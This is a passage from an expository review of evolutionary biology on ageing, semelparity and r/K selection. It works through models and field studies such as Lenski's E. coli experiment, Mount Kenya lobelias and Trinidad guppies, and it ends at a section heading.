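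Danger limits the value of repair, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that an animal's body lasts for 10 breeding seasons, that extra repair would make it last for 20, and that the animal breeds equally well in each season it survives. As before, deaths among newborns keep the population steady. If 95 percent of adults survive other dangers each year, the extra repair is worthwhile as long as it reduces the number of offspring each season by less than 37 percent. If 80 percent survive, the limit is about 10 percent. If only half survive, it is 0.1 percent, because almost no animal would live long enough to benefit.

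Each improvement is also worth less than the last. With 95 percent survival, doubling the body's life again, from 20 seasons to 40, is worth giving up at most 26 percent of each season's offspring, and doubling it from 40 to 80 is worth giving up at most 11 percent. Selection will therefore not produce a body that lasts indefinitely if each improvement still reduces reproduction by a substantial share.

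Lemaître and colleagues argue that Kirkwood's theory is a special case of Williams's, though many biologists have treated it as an alternative. A gene that diverts energy from repair to growth or breeding is helpful early in life but harmful later, even if it divides the energy in the same way throughout life. Kirkwood's theory adds that accumulated damage causes ageing and that limited resources prevent the body from repairing this damage.

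Experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans* challenge the second claim. According to *Scaling life as an interspecies hallmark of aging* (2025), removing the cells that produce eggs and sperm lengthens the worms' lives, but removing the whole reproductive organ does not. Both operations make the worms sterile, so the difference shows that saving energy on eggs is not enough to lengthen life. It also suggests that the remaining tissue of the reproductive organ sends a signal that lengthens life. This signal might still work by directing energy to repair, so the result does not rule out a trade-off.

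The role of damage is also in dispute. *Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy* (2024) calls the evidence for the disposable soma theory limited. DNA damage is a major cause of cancer, but it is much less clear that molecular damage is the main cause of cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes.

Another explanation, the hyperfunction theory, is that processes that help a young animal grow continue too strongly in later life. Lemaître and colleagues discuss one such process, the TOR pathway, which promotes growth. Suppressing it lengthens life in very different laboratory animals. Williams's gene for hardening bone would work in the same way, and neither case requires a shortage of energy. If hyperfunction is the main cause of ageing, turning such a process down in adulthood might lengthen life without reducing reproduction. The disposable soma theory, by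 contrast, predicts that slowing ageing through better repair will reduce reproduction.

### Do more dangerous lives lead to faster ageing?

Williams predicted that species with higher adult death rates would age faster. He noted that birds, which can fly away from predators, live longer than mammals of similar size. Among 45 birds with reliable records of maximum age, only the ostrich and the emu could not fly, and despite their large size, both were among the four with the shortest maximum lifespans. *The evolution of ageing* (2024) reports that protective traits such as shells and life in trees or underground are important predictors of lifespan in land vertebrates.

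These comparisons have other possible explanations. CSHL Press' *Phenotypic Evolution* describes a later suggestion by Williams that birds usually finish growing long before they breed, so they need bodies that can maintain themselves at full size for a long time. Selection could have produced longer lives this way after flight reduced predation, but this makes it harder to attribute the whole difference in lifespan to predators.

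The theory also has a problem. Extra deaths that strike all ages equally make an animal less likely to reach old age, but they also slow the population's growth, which makes late offspring count for more. Suppose 90 percent of adults survive each year and the population grows by a factor of 1.2. Breeding a year later then counts for 0.9/1.2, or 75 percent, as much as breeding now. If a new danger kills a sixth of all individuals each year, adult survival falls to 75 percent and the growth factor falls to 1. Breeding a year later still counts for 75 percent as much, so selection for late survival has not changed.

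The effect of danger therefore depends on what limits the population. In *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017) modelled animals that divide their resources among growth, repair and reproduction, and added deaths that repair could not prevent. When crowding reduced fertility or killed the young, the added deaths favoured earlier maturity and less repair, as Williams would have expected. When crowding killed animals of all ages equally, the added deaths had no effect, because deaths from crowding fell enough to compensate.

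Extra deaths can even favour slower lives if crowding mainly reduces the survival of older individuals, according to *The pace and shape of ant ageing* (2025). Dańko and colleagues describe the evidence on Williams's prediction as mixed, with many studies finding the expected pattern and others not. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how crowding acts, which comparisons of death rates alone cannot reveal.

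The age at which the death rate drops also matters. Lenart, Psalmon and Towbin (2025), in *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging*, simulated populations of 10,000 individuals that could breed from age 15. They reduced the death rate by 20 percent from a chosen age onward. Slower ageing had no disadvantage in these simulations, so it evolved in every case. It evolved more slowly when the reduction began early in life and faster when it began late. The switch usually came near the age of first breeding.

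Lenart and colleagues explain that better survival in youth increases the population's potential to grow, which makes late reproduction less important. Better survival later in life mainly increases the number of adults that can benefit from ageing slowly. Greater safety can therefore weaken selection against ageing if most of it comes before breeding begins.

### Growth and survival in bacteria

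Some organisms that reproduce by dividing also age. Williams expected ageing only where parent and offspring are distinct. He described a flatworm that reproduces by splitting off its tail end. Lines of successive tail ends continued for long periods, while the head ends, which kept most of the old tissue, eventually died. CSHL Press cites a similar 2005 finding in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which divides asymmetrically and also ages. It does so even though a dividing bacterium might seem to have no soma to neglect, because its whole body becomes part of its offspring.

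Bacteria also have to divide resources between growth and upkeep. In the model in *Implications of Aging in Bacteria*, a cell puts a fraction ρ of its resources into growth and reproduction and the rest into maintenance. The best value of ρ is always below 1. Suppose, for example, that cells multiply at a rate of ρ an hour and die at a rate of 0.01/(1 − ρ) an hour. The population then grows fastest, at a net rate of 0.8 an hour, when cells put 10 percent of their resources into maintenance. If they put in only 1 percent, the population shrinks.

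If the danger rises fourfold, so that the death rate is 0.04/(1 − ρ), the best share for maintenance doubles to 20 percent. Greater danger favours more maintenance here because maintenance reduces the death rate. Adding deaths that maintenance cannot prevent would not change the best division. The advantage of maintenance also depends on assuming that cells die very quickly without it.

Starvation creates a different trade-off if the cells that grow fastest on plentiful food die sooner when it runs out. Suppose one strain grows at a rate of 1.0 an hour and another at 0.9. After five hours of growth, the faster strain has increased by 65 percent relative to the slower one. If the food then runs out, and the faster strain dies at a rate of 0.5 a day while the slower one dies at 0.3, the faster strain loses its advantage after two and a half days. It wins only if food usually returns sooner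 than that.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* provides evidence about adaptation to different foods. In 1988, he started twelve populations from a common ancestor, and each day researchers moved 1 percent of each culture to fresh medium in which glucose was the main food. The cells multiplied about a hundredfold a day, or 6.6 generations, and never went without food for long. The experiment therefore selected for quick growth on glucose far more than for surviving without food.

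Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported in 2000 that these populations had lost some of their ability to use other foods over 20,000 generations. The evidence suggests that the losses were side effects of adapting to glucose, rather than the result of mutations damaging genes the cells no longer needed. Most of the losses came early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest to glucose. Several populations had also evolved high mutation rates, but they had not lost significantly more abilities than the rest.

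The sugar ribose gives the clearest case. All twelve populations lost the ability to use it within 2,000 generations, or about 300 days. When researchers grew seven mutants that had lost this ability in competition with their parent strain on glucose, the mutants were about 1 to 2 percent fitter. According to CSHL Press, selection had favoured the deletions that caused the loss.

A strain that evolves to grow faster in one set of conditions may do worse in another, as with glucose and ribose, or it may lose very little. CSHL Press also describes extensive work on *E. coli* evolving at different temperatures, which surprisingly found no strong trade-offs.

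## When does selection favour spending everything on a single reproduction?

Pacific salmon, many octopuses and annual plants are semelparous, which means they put nearly everything they have into one breeding attempt and then die. Breeding repeatedly is called iteroparity. In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) found reports of semelparity in about 5,000 of the roughly one million named animal species, or 0.5 percent. In *Revising the global biogeography of annual and perennial plants*, Poppenwimer, Mayrose and DeMalach (2023) found that 6 percent of plant species are annuals, half the usual textbook figure.

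The difference in effort between the two life histories can be fairly small. In the salmon family, semelparous species use more than 70 percent of their energy reserves while breeding, and iteroparous species use less than 60 percent. Hughes (2017) argues in *Between semelparity and iteroparity* that the two are ends of a continuum. Male chinook salmon, for example, usually die after spawning, but some hatchery males have recovered and spawned a second or third time.

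### Cole's paradox

In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared an annual with a perennial that lives forever. If every seed survives to breed the next year, an annual that makes B seeds leaves B plants, while a perennial that makes B′ seeds leaves B′ + 1, because the parent is still alive. An annual can therefore match the growth of a perennial that makes 1,000 seeds by making 1,001. Cole wrote, as quoted by Hughes, that becoming perennial "would be exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size".

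Most species breed repeatedly, even though one more seed should take far less energy than the roots and reserves that keep a plant alive until the next season. By that reasoning, selection should have made nearly every species semelparous.

### The survival of young and adults

Cole's comparison gives a seed and an established adult the same chance of being alive next year. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by letting these chances differ. If c is the chance that a newborn survives its first year and s is the chance that an adult survives the year, the annual's growth factor is cB and the perennial's is cB′ + s. The two are equal when

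B = B′ + s/c.

Cole's answer of one extra offspring is correct whenever young and adults survive equally well, since s/c is then 1. But most newborns die. If 1 percent of seeds and 80 percent of adults survive the year, the annual needs 0.8/0.01 = 80 extra seeds. Adult survival of 80 percent is not especially high for a perennial. *Alternative states in plant communities driven by a life-history tradeoff* (2018), which models grassland plants, uses 80 to 99 percent.

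*Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result* (Gleeson 1987) explains both results in terms of reproductive value. A surviving parent is worth as much as one surviving offspring, so an 80 percent chance that the parent survives is worth 0.8 surviving offspring, or 80 seeds.

The table shows how the requirement changes for an annual competing with a perennial that makes 20 seeds a year.

| Seed survival (c) | Adult survival (s) | Perennial's growth factor | Extra seeds the annual needs | Annual's total, relative to the perennial's |
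|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 80 | 5 times |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 | 2 times |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 20 | 2 times |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.25 times |

Poor adult survival and good juvenile survival both make semelparity easier to evolve. In a steady population, an organism that breeds once must produce 1/(1 − P) times as many offspring to match an iteroparous rival as the rival produces per attempt, where P is the rival's chance of surviving from one attempt to the next. This ratio is also the number of times the rival can expect to breed.

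*A demographic model explains life-history variation in Arabis fecunda* (Lesica and Young, 2005) reports that annuals and biennials make about twice as many seeds as closely related iteroparous plants. Long-lived semelparous plants make about three to four times as many per flowering as their relatives. By the formula, selection favours a single reproduction that doubles seed output only if P is below 50 percent, and one that quadruples it only if P is below 75 percent.

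### The cost of getting to the breeding site

Semelparity is also more likely when any breeding attempt requires a large fixed expenditure. Suppose a fish starts the season with 100 units of stored energy and must keep 20 to have a chance of breeding again. If it spawns where it lives, keeping this reserve reduces the energy available for eggs from 100 units to 80. If it must first use 60 units to swim upriver, the same reserve reduces the energy for eggs from 40 to 20.

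A fish that keeps no reserve therefore produces 1.25 times as many eggs as one that keeps a reserve if there is no journey, and twice as many if there is. In a steady population without the journey, keeping a reserve is worthwhile if it gives the fish more than a 20 percent chance of breeding again. With the journey, that chance must be above 50 percent, even though the journey makes survival less likely. Fixed costs like this are one source of the upward-bending benefit curves that favour spending everything on a single reproduction.

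### Tests on mountain plants

Biologists cannot measure how often the adults of a fully semelparous species would survive if they put less into reproduction, because none of them do. The giant plant *Lobelia telekii*, which grows on dry, rocky slopes, flowers once and dies. In *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, Young (1990) therefore studied a close relative, *Lobelia keniensis*, which flowers repeatedly and grows mostly on wetter ground. Young measured its survival and flowering at three sites, the driest of which was within the usual habitat of *L. telekii*.

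Adults rarely died in any one year, but in dry places they waited a long time between flowerings. At the drier of the two main sites, 98.4 percent survived each year and a plant flowered about every 14 years, so about one in five died between flowerings. To do better by flowering only once, a plant there would have to make five times as many seeds. It would need about 13 times as many at the wet site and fewer than three times as many at the driest site.

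Young compared the two species where their habitats meet and estimated that flowering once increases output three- to fivefold. The model therefore predicts repeated flowering at the wet site, no clear advantage for either life history at the dry one and a single flowering at the driest, which matches where the two species grow. But the result for the driest site comes from only 30 adults, three of which died in three and a half years. If only two had died, a single flowering would have needed to increase output nearly fourfold to be favoured, which is within the estimated range, so either life history could have been favoured.

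Lesica and Young tested the same model within one species, *Arabis fecunda*, a small plant from Montana. Some individuals flower modestly from side buds and survive, while others turn their central bud into a large flowering stem and die. A plant may also flower modestly for several years before the flowering that kills it.

| Site | Yearly survival of plants that flower modestly | Seed increase needed to favour fatal flowering | Seed increase measured | Adults that flowered fatally |
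|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charleys Gulch | 92% | More than 10 times | 2.7 times | 3% |
| Lime Gulch | 72% | 3.25 times | 3.0 times | 26% |
| Vipond Park | 63% | 2.36 times | 3.7 times | 36% |

Fatal flowering was more common where adults survived less well, as the model predicts. The match is not exact, because most plants at Vipond Park did not flower fatally even though the measured increase was well above the required one. Lesica and Young suggest that plants in better spots are more likely to survive than the average plant at the site. Another possibility is that the plants that flowered fatally were already larger, in which case the comparison overstates what an average plant would gain.

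The difference between sites may be partly inherited. When Lesica and Young grew seeds from two of the sites in a shared garden, 11 of 15 offspring of fatally flowering plants from Vipond Park also flowered fatally, compared with none of the four offspring of modestly flowering plants from Charleys Gulch.

### Why annuals are common where summers are dry

A drought that kills established plants may leave dry seeds in the soil unharmed, so it lowers s much more than c. Annuals should therefore be most common where summers are hot and dry. Poppenwimer and colleagues tested this in 682 regions worldwide, using the share of annuals among herbaceous (non-woody) species. The region around Tel Aviv and the Chihuahuan Desert of North America have the same average yearly temperature, but in the hottest three months the Tel Aviv region gets 6 millimetres of rain and the Chihuahuan Desert gets 157.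 Annuals make up 51 percent of herbaceous species around Tel Aviv and 36 percent in the Chihuahuan Desert, even though Tel Aviv gets more rain over the year.

The same pattern appears within single plant families and within the southern African genus *Heliophila*. *Lifespan outperforms climate as a predictor of wood functional traits* reports that perennials in this genus tended to evolve in wetter places.

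Harsh seasons do not always favour annuals. Hjertaas, Preston and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent evolution of the annual life history syndrome from perennial ancestors*, note that long northern winters do not seem to have favoured them. Plants there may grow too slowly to complete a life cycle in one short summer. Seeds may also survive poorly in the fairly warm, moist soil under snow, though this has yet to be tested. If seeds do survive poorly there, northern winters reduce c as well as s, and the annual gains little.

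### Tests on animals

Salmon and their relatives fit the prediction about fixed costs. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez describe a comparison by Crespi and Teo (2002) in which the semelparous species made long, risky migrations from the sea to the upper reaches of rivers. Freshwater populations that travelled only short distances bred repeatedly and laid smaller eggs. But inherited death after spawning seems to have evolved only once in female salmon, so the semelparous species do not provide several independent tests.

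Other fish provide separate evidence. Capelin breed only once in populations that migrate to the deep ocean to spawn, but repeatedly in populations that spawn on beaches. Female European conger eels migrate to deep water, spawn and die, whereas the males live there permanently and can breed again.

In other animals the danger comes after the young are born. Females of the wolf spider *Geolycosa domifex* raise their young in a sealed burrow and must open it to let them out. Wasps then kill more than 99 percent of the mothers. In Death Valley, female desert woodrats grow large enough to raise big litters, but in hot years their size makes them overheat and die the following summer. Smith and Charnov calculated that a smaller female would survive to breed again but produce fewer young over two seasons than a large female does in one.

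Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that biologists have proposed high adult mortality after breeding as the cause in 96 percent of the semelparous species for which they have any explanation. That figure overstates the evidence, because about 930 of these species are octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, all covered by one untested hypothesis that their ancestors became easy prey when they evolved soft bodies. Among the remaining 87 species, biologists have proposed high adult mortality after breeding for 47, or 54 percent.

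### When only the males die

Adult mortality cannot explain semelparity in antechinuses, small Australian marsupials in which all the males die within a few weeks of their first mating season. Females share the males' nests and home ranges but can survive to breed in a second year, so the environment alone would not kill almost every male that put less effort into mating.

The likely cause is competition to father young. Females mate with several males, and each mating can last 12 to 14 hours, which keeps rivals away. If a little more effort lets a male displace his rivals, the benefit of effort may rise most steeply near the maximum. That would favour putting everything into one attempt, even where adults could survive well. In species with stronger signs of competition between sperm, such as larger testes, fewer males survive after mating. But no one has measured how the benefit changes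 with effort in these animals.

Researchers have looked for such curves in plants. In yuccas and agaves that flower once, taller flowering stems attracted more pollinators and set fruit from a larger share of their flowers. Young and Augspurger (1991), in *Ecology and Evolution of Long-lived Semelparous Plants*, point out that, based on later experiments, pollinators may not limit fruit or seed production in some of these species. In *L. telekii*, plants with stems twice as tall produce about four times as many seeds, but the tallest stems grow on wetter ground, so extra water may account for both the height and the extra seeds.

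### Could breeding once evolve without any benefit?

Exhaustion is not always the direct cause of death. If researchers remove a brooding octopus's optic glands, which produce hormones, she starts feeding again and lives a few months longer. Castrated male antechinuses also survive the mating season. Because such deaths follow an inherited programme, semelparity may sometimes evolve through harmful mutations rather than through selection for a larger brood.

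*Senescence evolution under the catastrophic accumulation of deleterious mutations* describes a model in which mutations that kill adults build up until animals die soon after they mature. The build-up goes further when adults often die of other causes, so an association between dangerous conditions and semelparity fits this model as well as the Charnov–Schaffer one. A large single brood also fits both models, because selection favours putting everything into the first attempt once an animal has no chance of breeding again. *Arabis fecunda* is better evidence for a trade-off, since some plants flower modestly for years, then produce a much larger crop of seeds and die.

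Semelparity can also evolve back into repeated breeding, which Williams had doubted. *Octopus chierchiae*, whose ancestors bred once, still produces only one supply of eggs but releases it in several batches.

### Growing before the single attempt

Even semelparous organisms make almost no reproductive effort for most of their lives. *L. telekii* grows for an estimated 40 to 60 years before it flowers, then converts its stem and roots into a flowering stem that can be more than three metres tall. Young and Augspurger describe the same transfer of stored resources in other long-lived plants that flower once.

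A plant that flowered as soon as it could would have little to put into reproduction. Young counted the seeds from eleven *L. telekii* stems. The two shortest, 10 and 15 centimetres long, produced none, while the two longest, at just over two metres, produced about 870,000 and 1.3 million.

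## Does crowding favour slower reproduction?

In *The Theory of Island Biogeography* (1967), the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson argued that selection changes as a population fills its habitat. The first colonists of an island have more food than they can use, so selection favours those that turn it into offspring fastest. Once the island is full, food and space are short, and selection favours those that can persist on little. Many biologists later drew the much broader conclusion that crowding favours late breeding, small families and long lives.

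### Two types in a filling habitat

The narrower argument uses the logistic equation, the standard simple model of a population whose growth slows with crowding:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

N is the number of individuals, and dN/dt is its rate of change. r is the continuous growth rate in an almost empty habitat, and K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which births and deaths balance. Growth per individual is r(1 − N/K), which falls linearly from r to zero as N rises from zero to K.

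Suppose type A has r = 1 and K = 100, while type B has r = 0.5 and K = 120. They share the same resources, so the growth of each type depends on the total number of individuals.

| Total population | Type A: growth rate per individual | Type B: growth rate per individual |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 120 | −0.20 | 0 |

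If the habitat starts with one individual of each type, A soon leads. After about 10 units of time the total reaches 100, with roughly 86 A and 14 B. A then stops increasing, but B still grows at about 8 percent per unit of time. As B pushes the total above 100, A starts to decline. The two are equal in number at about time 28, and by time 50 only about 4 of the 118 individuals are A.

MacArthur and Wilson called selection for types like A in uncrowded populations r-selection, and selection for types like B in crowded ones K-selection. Which type wins depends on how much time the population spends near its carrying capacity. If storms kill 90 percent of both types at regular intervals, A wins when the storms are less than about 16 time units apart, and B wins when they are less frequent. Predators can favour A even when the population size stays constant. If they kill both types at a steady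 rate above about 0.14, they hold the total below 86, and A replaces B.

The reversal occurs because crowding affects A more than B. Each additional individual lowers A's growth rate by 0.01 and B's by only about 0.004. The reversal also requires a trade-off between r and K, since a type with an r of 1 and a K of 120 would beat both A and B. The equation does not specify how B tolerates crowding. B might digest its food better, feed faster or survive in its own waste, and none of these traits would necessarily make it breed later or live longer.

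### Pianka's lists

MacArthur and Wilson made few predictions about particular traits. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002), in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*, found them all in a single paragraph, which suggests that r-selection favours gathering food quickly and converting it into offspring, and that K-selection favours using it efficiently. In 1970 Eric Pianka extended the idea to whole life histories, in a table that he had drawn up for an elementary biology class at the University of Texas. Its main entries were these:

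| Feature | r-selection | K-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Variable or unpredictable | Fairly constant or predictable |
| Deaths | Often catastrophic, whatever the density | More dependent on density |
| Development | Fast | Slow |
| First reproduction | Early | Late |
| Body size | Small | Large |
| Number of breeding attempts | One | Several |
| Lifespan | Short | Long |

The table was easy to apply, and biologists collected a lot of data to place species in one column or the other. But some species fit neither. *Lobelia telekii*, for example, breeds only once, like the species in the left column, but is large and lives for decades, like those in the right.

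Reznick and colleagues use a 1976 study of two lizard species to illustrate a common mistake, which was to infer the type of selection from a life history and then use it to explain that same life history. One species matured earlier and laid more clutches a season than the other, so K. W. Derickson classed it as r-selected and its relative as K-selected. He predicted that the first species would have more food, store more fat and put less into each offspring, and most of the predictions held. But nobody had measured how much either population fluctuated, whether crowding limited it, or how many lizards of each age died. Predators might have produced the same differences.

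Stearns criticized this lack of rigour in reviews published in 1976 and 1977. Henry Wilbur and two colleagues had already complained in 1974 that explaining life histories by a single selective pressure had "obscured rather than elucidated" their evolution. Reznick and colleagues point out that the traits in the right-hand column do not follow from MacArthur and Wilson's theory and seem to be there mainly as opposites of the traits on the left.

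### Selection in crowded bottles

Biologists can test the narrow theory's prediction in the laboratory. Mueller and Ayala (1981), in *Trade-off between r-selection and K-selection in Drosophila populations*, kept populations of fruit flies at low or high density for eight generations, then measured each population's growth at both densities. Flies from the low-density populations multiplied faster than those from the high-density populations when uncrowded and more slowly when crowded, the same pattern as types A and B in the example.

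Laurence Mueller and others later moved samples of flies that had lived at low density for nearly 200 generations into crowded cultures. After 25 generations, the transferred populations grew faster than the controls at high density and more slowly at low density. This is good evidence for the trade-off because it appeared in populations that came from uncrowded stock.

But the crowded flies did not evolve the life history in Pianka's right-hand column. Their larvae fed faster and climbed higher above the food before turning into pupae. Both traits should help a larva among many competitors, but faster feeding differs from the efficient use of food that MacArthur and Wilson expected. Reznick and colleagues describe a similar result from wild mosquitoes whose larvae live in the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants. Populations that had experienced consistently different densities differed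 in competitive ability but not in life-history traits.

The trade-off does not always appear. *Adaptation to larval crowding in Drosophila ananassae* describes populations of another fruit fly after 69 generations of selection under crowding. These populations averaged 56 flies per vial, compared with 44 for the controls, and grew faster at high density. Growth rates at low density did not clearly differ, although the measurements were too noisy to rule out a small loss.

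Bacteria gave a clearer negative result. Luckinbill (1984), in *An Experimental Analysis of a Life History Theory*, kept populations of *E. coli* under either density-dependent or density-independent controls for up to 400 generations. When strains from the two treatments competed, neither had the advantage that the theory predicts. Both kinds of selection had favoured growth. The same bacteria could survive up to seven weeks of starvation at high density. A cell that can switch between rapid growth and endurance has less need to specialize in either, which may be why two distinct types did not evolve.

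*The unconstrained evolution of fast and efficient antibiotic-resistant bacterial genomes* (Reding-Roman, Hewlett and colleagues, 2017) offers a more general explanation for the mixed results. When microbes live on a fixed amount of glucose, the final population (K) equals that amount multiplied by the yield, which is the number of cells produced from each unit of glucose. The growth rate (r) equals the rate of glucose uptake multiplied by the same yield. A mutation that raises the yield without slowing uptake therefore raises both r and K. There should be a trade-off between them only where glucose is plentiful and cells use it wastefully.

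The researchers tested this with strains of *E. coli* that carried two to seven copies (seven is normal) of the genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells need to make proteins. At a given glucose supply, strains with fewer copies reached larger populations, but growth could be fastest at an intermediate number. Deleting some copies could therefore increase both r and K, while deleting more increased K but lowered r. A population may thus increase both r and K for some time before it meets a trade-off, and an experiment that stops early or uses a different food supply could miss that trade-off.

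*Variation in the life history strategy underlies functional diversity of tumors* describes human cancer cell lines in which selection at different densities produced some cells that divided quickly and others that competed well under crowded conditions.

### Great tits in crowded woods

Wild birds also reproduce less when crowded. *Adaptive Density Dependence of Avian Clutch Size* (Both, Tinbergen and Visser, 2000) analysed more than thirty years of great tit records from the Hoge Veluwe in the Netherlands. The average clutch fell by 2.9 eggs for each additional breeding pair per hectare. In the years when the researchers experimented on broods, density ranged from about 0.3 to 1.05 pairs per hectare, which implies about two fewer eggs per clutch in the most crowded year than in the least crowded.

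To test whether this response was worthwhile, the researchers used eight years of experiments in which they had enlarged some broods and reduced others. They calculated the clutch size that would leave the most recruits and surviving parents, which, unlike the Lack clutch, takes into account second broods and the parent's survival. Extra chicks reduced the brood's survival and weight more in crowded years, so the best clutch was smaller in those years. When the researchers removed the effect of density on chicks in the nest from their model, the best clutch no longer changed with density.

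The parents' survival did not clearly depend on either density or brood size. Laying fewer eggs in a crowded year therefore seems to be advantageous because an additional chick adds less to the parent's fitness, rather than because a smaller brood helps the parent survive to breed again.

The calculated clutch size fell by at least seven eggs for each additional pair per hectare, a much steeper decline than the real one. If the birds had been responding too weakly, selection should have favoured larger clutches in sparse years and smaller ones in crowded years. Both and colleagues found no such pattern in the number of recruits from natural clutches, which suggests that the model was wrong. It left out the burden of producing and incubating eggs, which could explain why real clutches were smaller than predicted at low density, but not why they were larger than predicted at high density.

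This evidence supports the idea that density changes the best number of offspring. It does not show that crowded populations evolve an inherited tendency to breed slowly, because the same females lay more eggs in some years and fewer in others.

### Which individuals does crowding harm?

By about 1980, most theorists had replaced Pianka's scheme with models that follow births and deaths at each age. In these models, higher adult mortality favours earlier maturity and greater reproductive effort, and higher juvenile mortality favours the opposite. Crowding can favour either pattern, depending on which individuals it harms.

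In the earlier model of reproductive effort, the best effort for females in an uncrowded habitat is 0.46, and their numbers rise until crowding lowers the growth factor to 1. If crowding kills only the young, the best effort has fallen to 0.29 by then. If crowding reduces the survival of young and adults by the same proportion, the best effort stays at 0.46. If crowding kills only adults, the best effort reaches 1 before growth stops, meaning that females put everything into a single season.

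Crowding favours slower reproduction in the first case and the fastest possible reproduction in the last, although all three populations stabilize at their carrying capacities. Knowing only that a population is near its carrying capacity is therefore not enough to predict whether reproductive effort will evolve upward or downward.

### Moving guppies away from their predators

The best-known field test of the age-based models uses guppies, small fish that live in the mountain streams of Trinidad. In the lower reaches, they live with several predators, including the pike cichlid, which eats large guppies. Waterfalls keep these predators out of the upper reaches, where guppies live mainly with a killifish that sometimes eats small guppies. Guppies from the lower reaches mature younger and have larger litters of smaller young. The models predict this difference if the downstream predators mainly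 kill adults.

Researchers turned this comparison into an experiment by moving guppies from dangerous sites to streams above waterfalls where no guppies lived. *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) compares their descendants with fish from the original sites. The researchers raised both groups in the laboratory for two generations before measuring them, so the differences should be inherited. The table gives the age of males at maturity and of females at first birth, in days.

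| Stream and years since the move | Males from original site | Males from new site | Females from original site | Females from new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Cedro, 4 years | 60.6 | 72.7 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| El Cedro, 7.5 years | 47.3 | 52.5 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Aripo, 11 years | 48.6 | 58.2 | 85.6 | 93.5 |

After only four years, or about seven generations, males in El Cedro matured 12 days later. Females took longer to change, probably because they had less inherited variation in age at maturity for selection to act on. In the Aripo stream, the transplanted fish also evolved to have fewer and larger young and to put a smaller share of their food into reproduction early in life. The laboratory tests used different amounts of food, so only fish in the same row are directly comparable.

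These results confirmed the predicted direction of evolution, but evidence soon cast doubt on the proposed cause. Researchers marked and recaptured wild guppies at seven dangerous and seven safer sites, and found that death rates were higher at the dangerous sites by about the same amount for fish of every size. If crowding has no effect, or affects all ages equally, a uniform change in mortality should not alter the best age at maturity.

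Another problem came from simulations in which Reznick and colleagues used field data to predict how each kind of guppy would do in each kind of stream, starting with 150 fish and ignoring crowding. In the safer streams, populations of guppies from dangerous sites passed 1,000 fish within a year, whereas local populations averaged 320 after three years. In the dangerous streams, 15 of 20 populations of guppies from safer sites died out within three years, compared with 4 of 20 local populations. The faster-breeding type did better in both kinds of stream, so the slower type should not have evolved.

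Crowding could resolve both problems. Guppies become much more numerous without large predators, and sites with these predators have only about a quarter of the guppy biomass per square metre. The safer streams are also narrower and more shaded, so they grow less of the algae that guppies eat. In a later analysis that included the effects of density, the two life histories were equally fit, each in its own environment.

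In *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment to separate the direct effect of losing predators from the effect of the crowding that follows. They moved guppies from one dangerous site into four streams, each starting with 38 to 64 pairs. They counted the fish every month and measured the inherited age and size at maturity of males every year. If lower mortality alone drove the change, evolution should have been fastest at the start, when the fish were furthest from their new optimum. If crowding drove it, evolution should have begun only after the population had grown enough to deplete its food.

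Evolution did lag, and the delay matched the rise in density, which is hard to explain by predators alone. In separate experiments, researchers changed the number of guppies in natural streams and found that crowding reduces births or the survival of the young but does not increase adult deaths. When crowding works this way, an equal drop in mortality at every age favours later maturity, so the model can explain later maturity without assuming that predators prefer adults. A lag can have other causes, such as a shortage of inherited variation, and the detailed family records that help to rule this out came from only one of the four streams.

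In short experiments in artificial streams, guppies from the safer streams were also less sensitive to high density. The two kinds of guppy therefore resemble types A and B, since one multiplies faster in sparse conditions and the other tolerates crowding better. Here the tolerant type does breed later and put less into each litter, as Pianka's table predicts.

### Fast and slow species

Guppies do not match the table in every respect, because a type that breeds fast in the wild does not necessarily wear out sooner. *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* compared fish from two dangerous and two safer sites in a laboratory without predators. Those from the dangerous sites matured earlier and bred more, but also had lower death rates throughout life and lived longer.

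Species that mature early tend to breed prolifically and live short lives. Biologists call this pattern the fast–slow continuum. Among mammals, mice are near the fast end and elephants near the slow end. Body size explains part of the pattern, because large animals take longer to grow. But in 1990 Daniel Promislow and Paul Harvey found that mammals with high death rates matured earlier and had larger litters than other mammals of similar weight.

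The fast–slow continuum keeps the most useful part of Pianka's table, the observation that certain traits often occur together, but doesn't attribute this pattern to crowding. A single scale may be too simple, though. *Contrasting patterns of density‐dependent selection at different life stages* argues that crowding can select for different traits at different life stages, and so create more than one fast–slow axis.

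Biologists still study density-dependent selection, in which the fittest type changes with population density, but they no longer assume that crowding generally favours slower reproduction. In simulations by Tim Benton and Alastair Grant (1999), which combined crowding with random variation, reproductive effort could evolve in either direction. It tended to fall when crowding and random variation both affected survival, and to rise when both affected fecundity, because organisms did best by putting more resources into whichever was affected.

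Researchers also disagree about the effect of scarce food, the most obvious result of crowding. Gadgil and Bossert predicted that it would favour later maturity and lower reproductive effort, while Kozłowski and others predicted the reverse. According to Reznick and colleagues, the two models use different measures of fitness and make different assumptions about how food affects survival and fecundity at each age. Researchers can decide between them for a particular species only by changing its density or food supply and recording which individuals die, which grow more slowly and which have fewer young.

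## Why does an unpredictable environment favour holding back?

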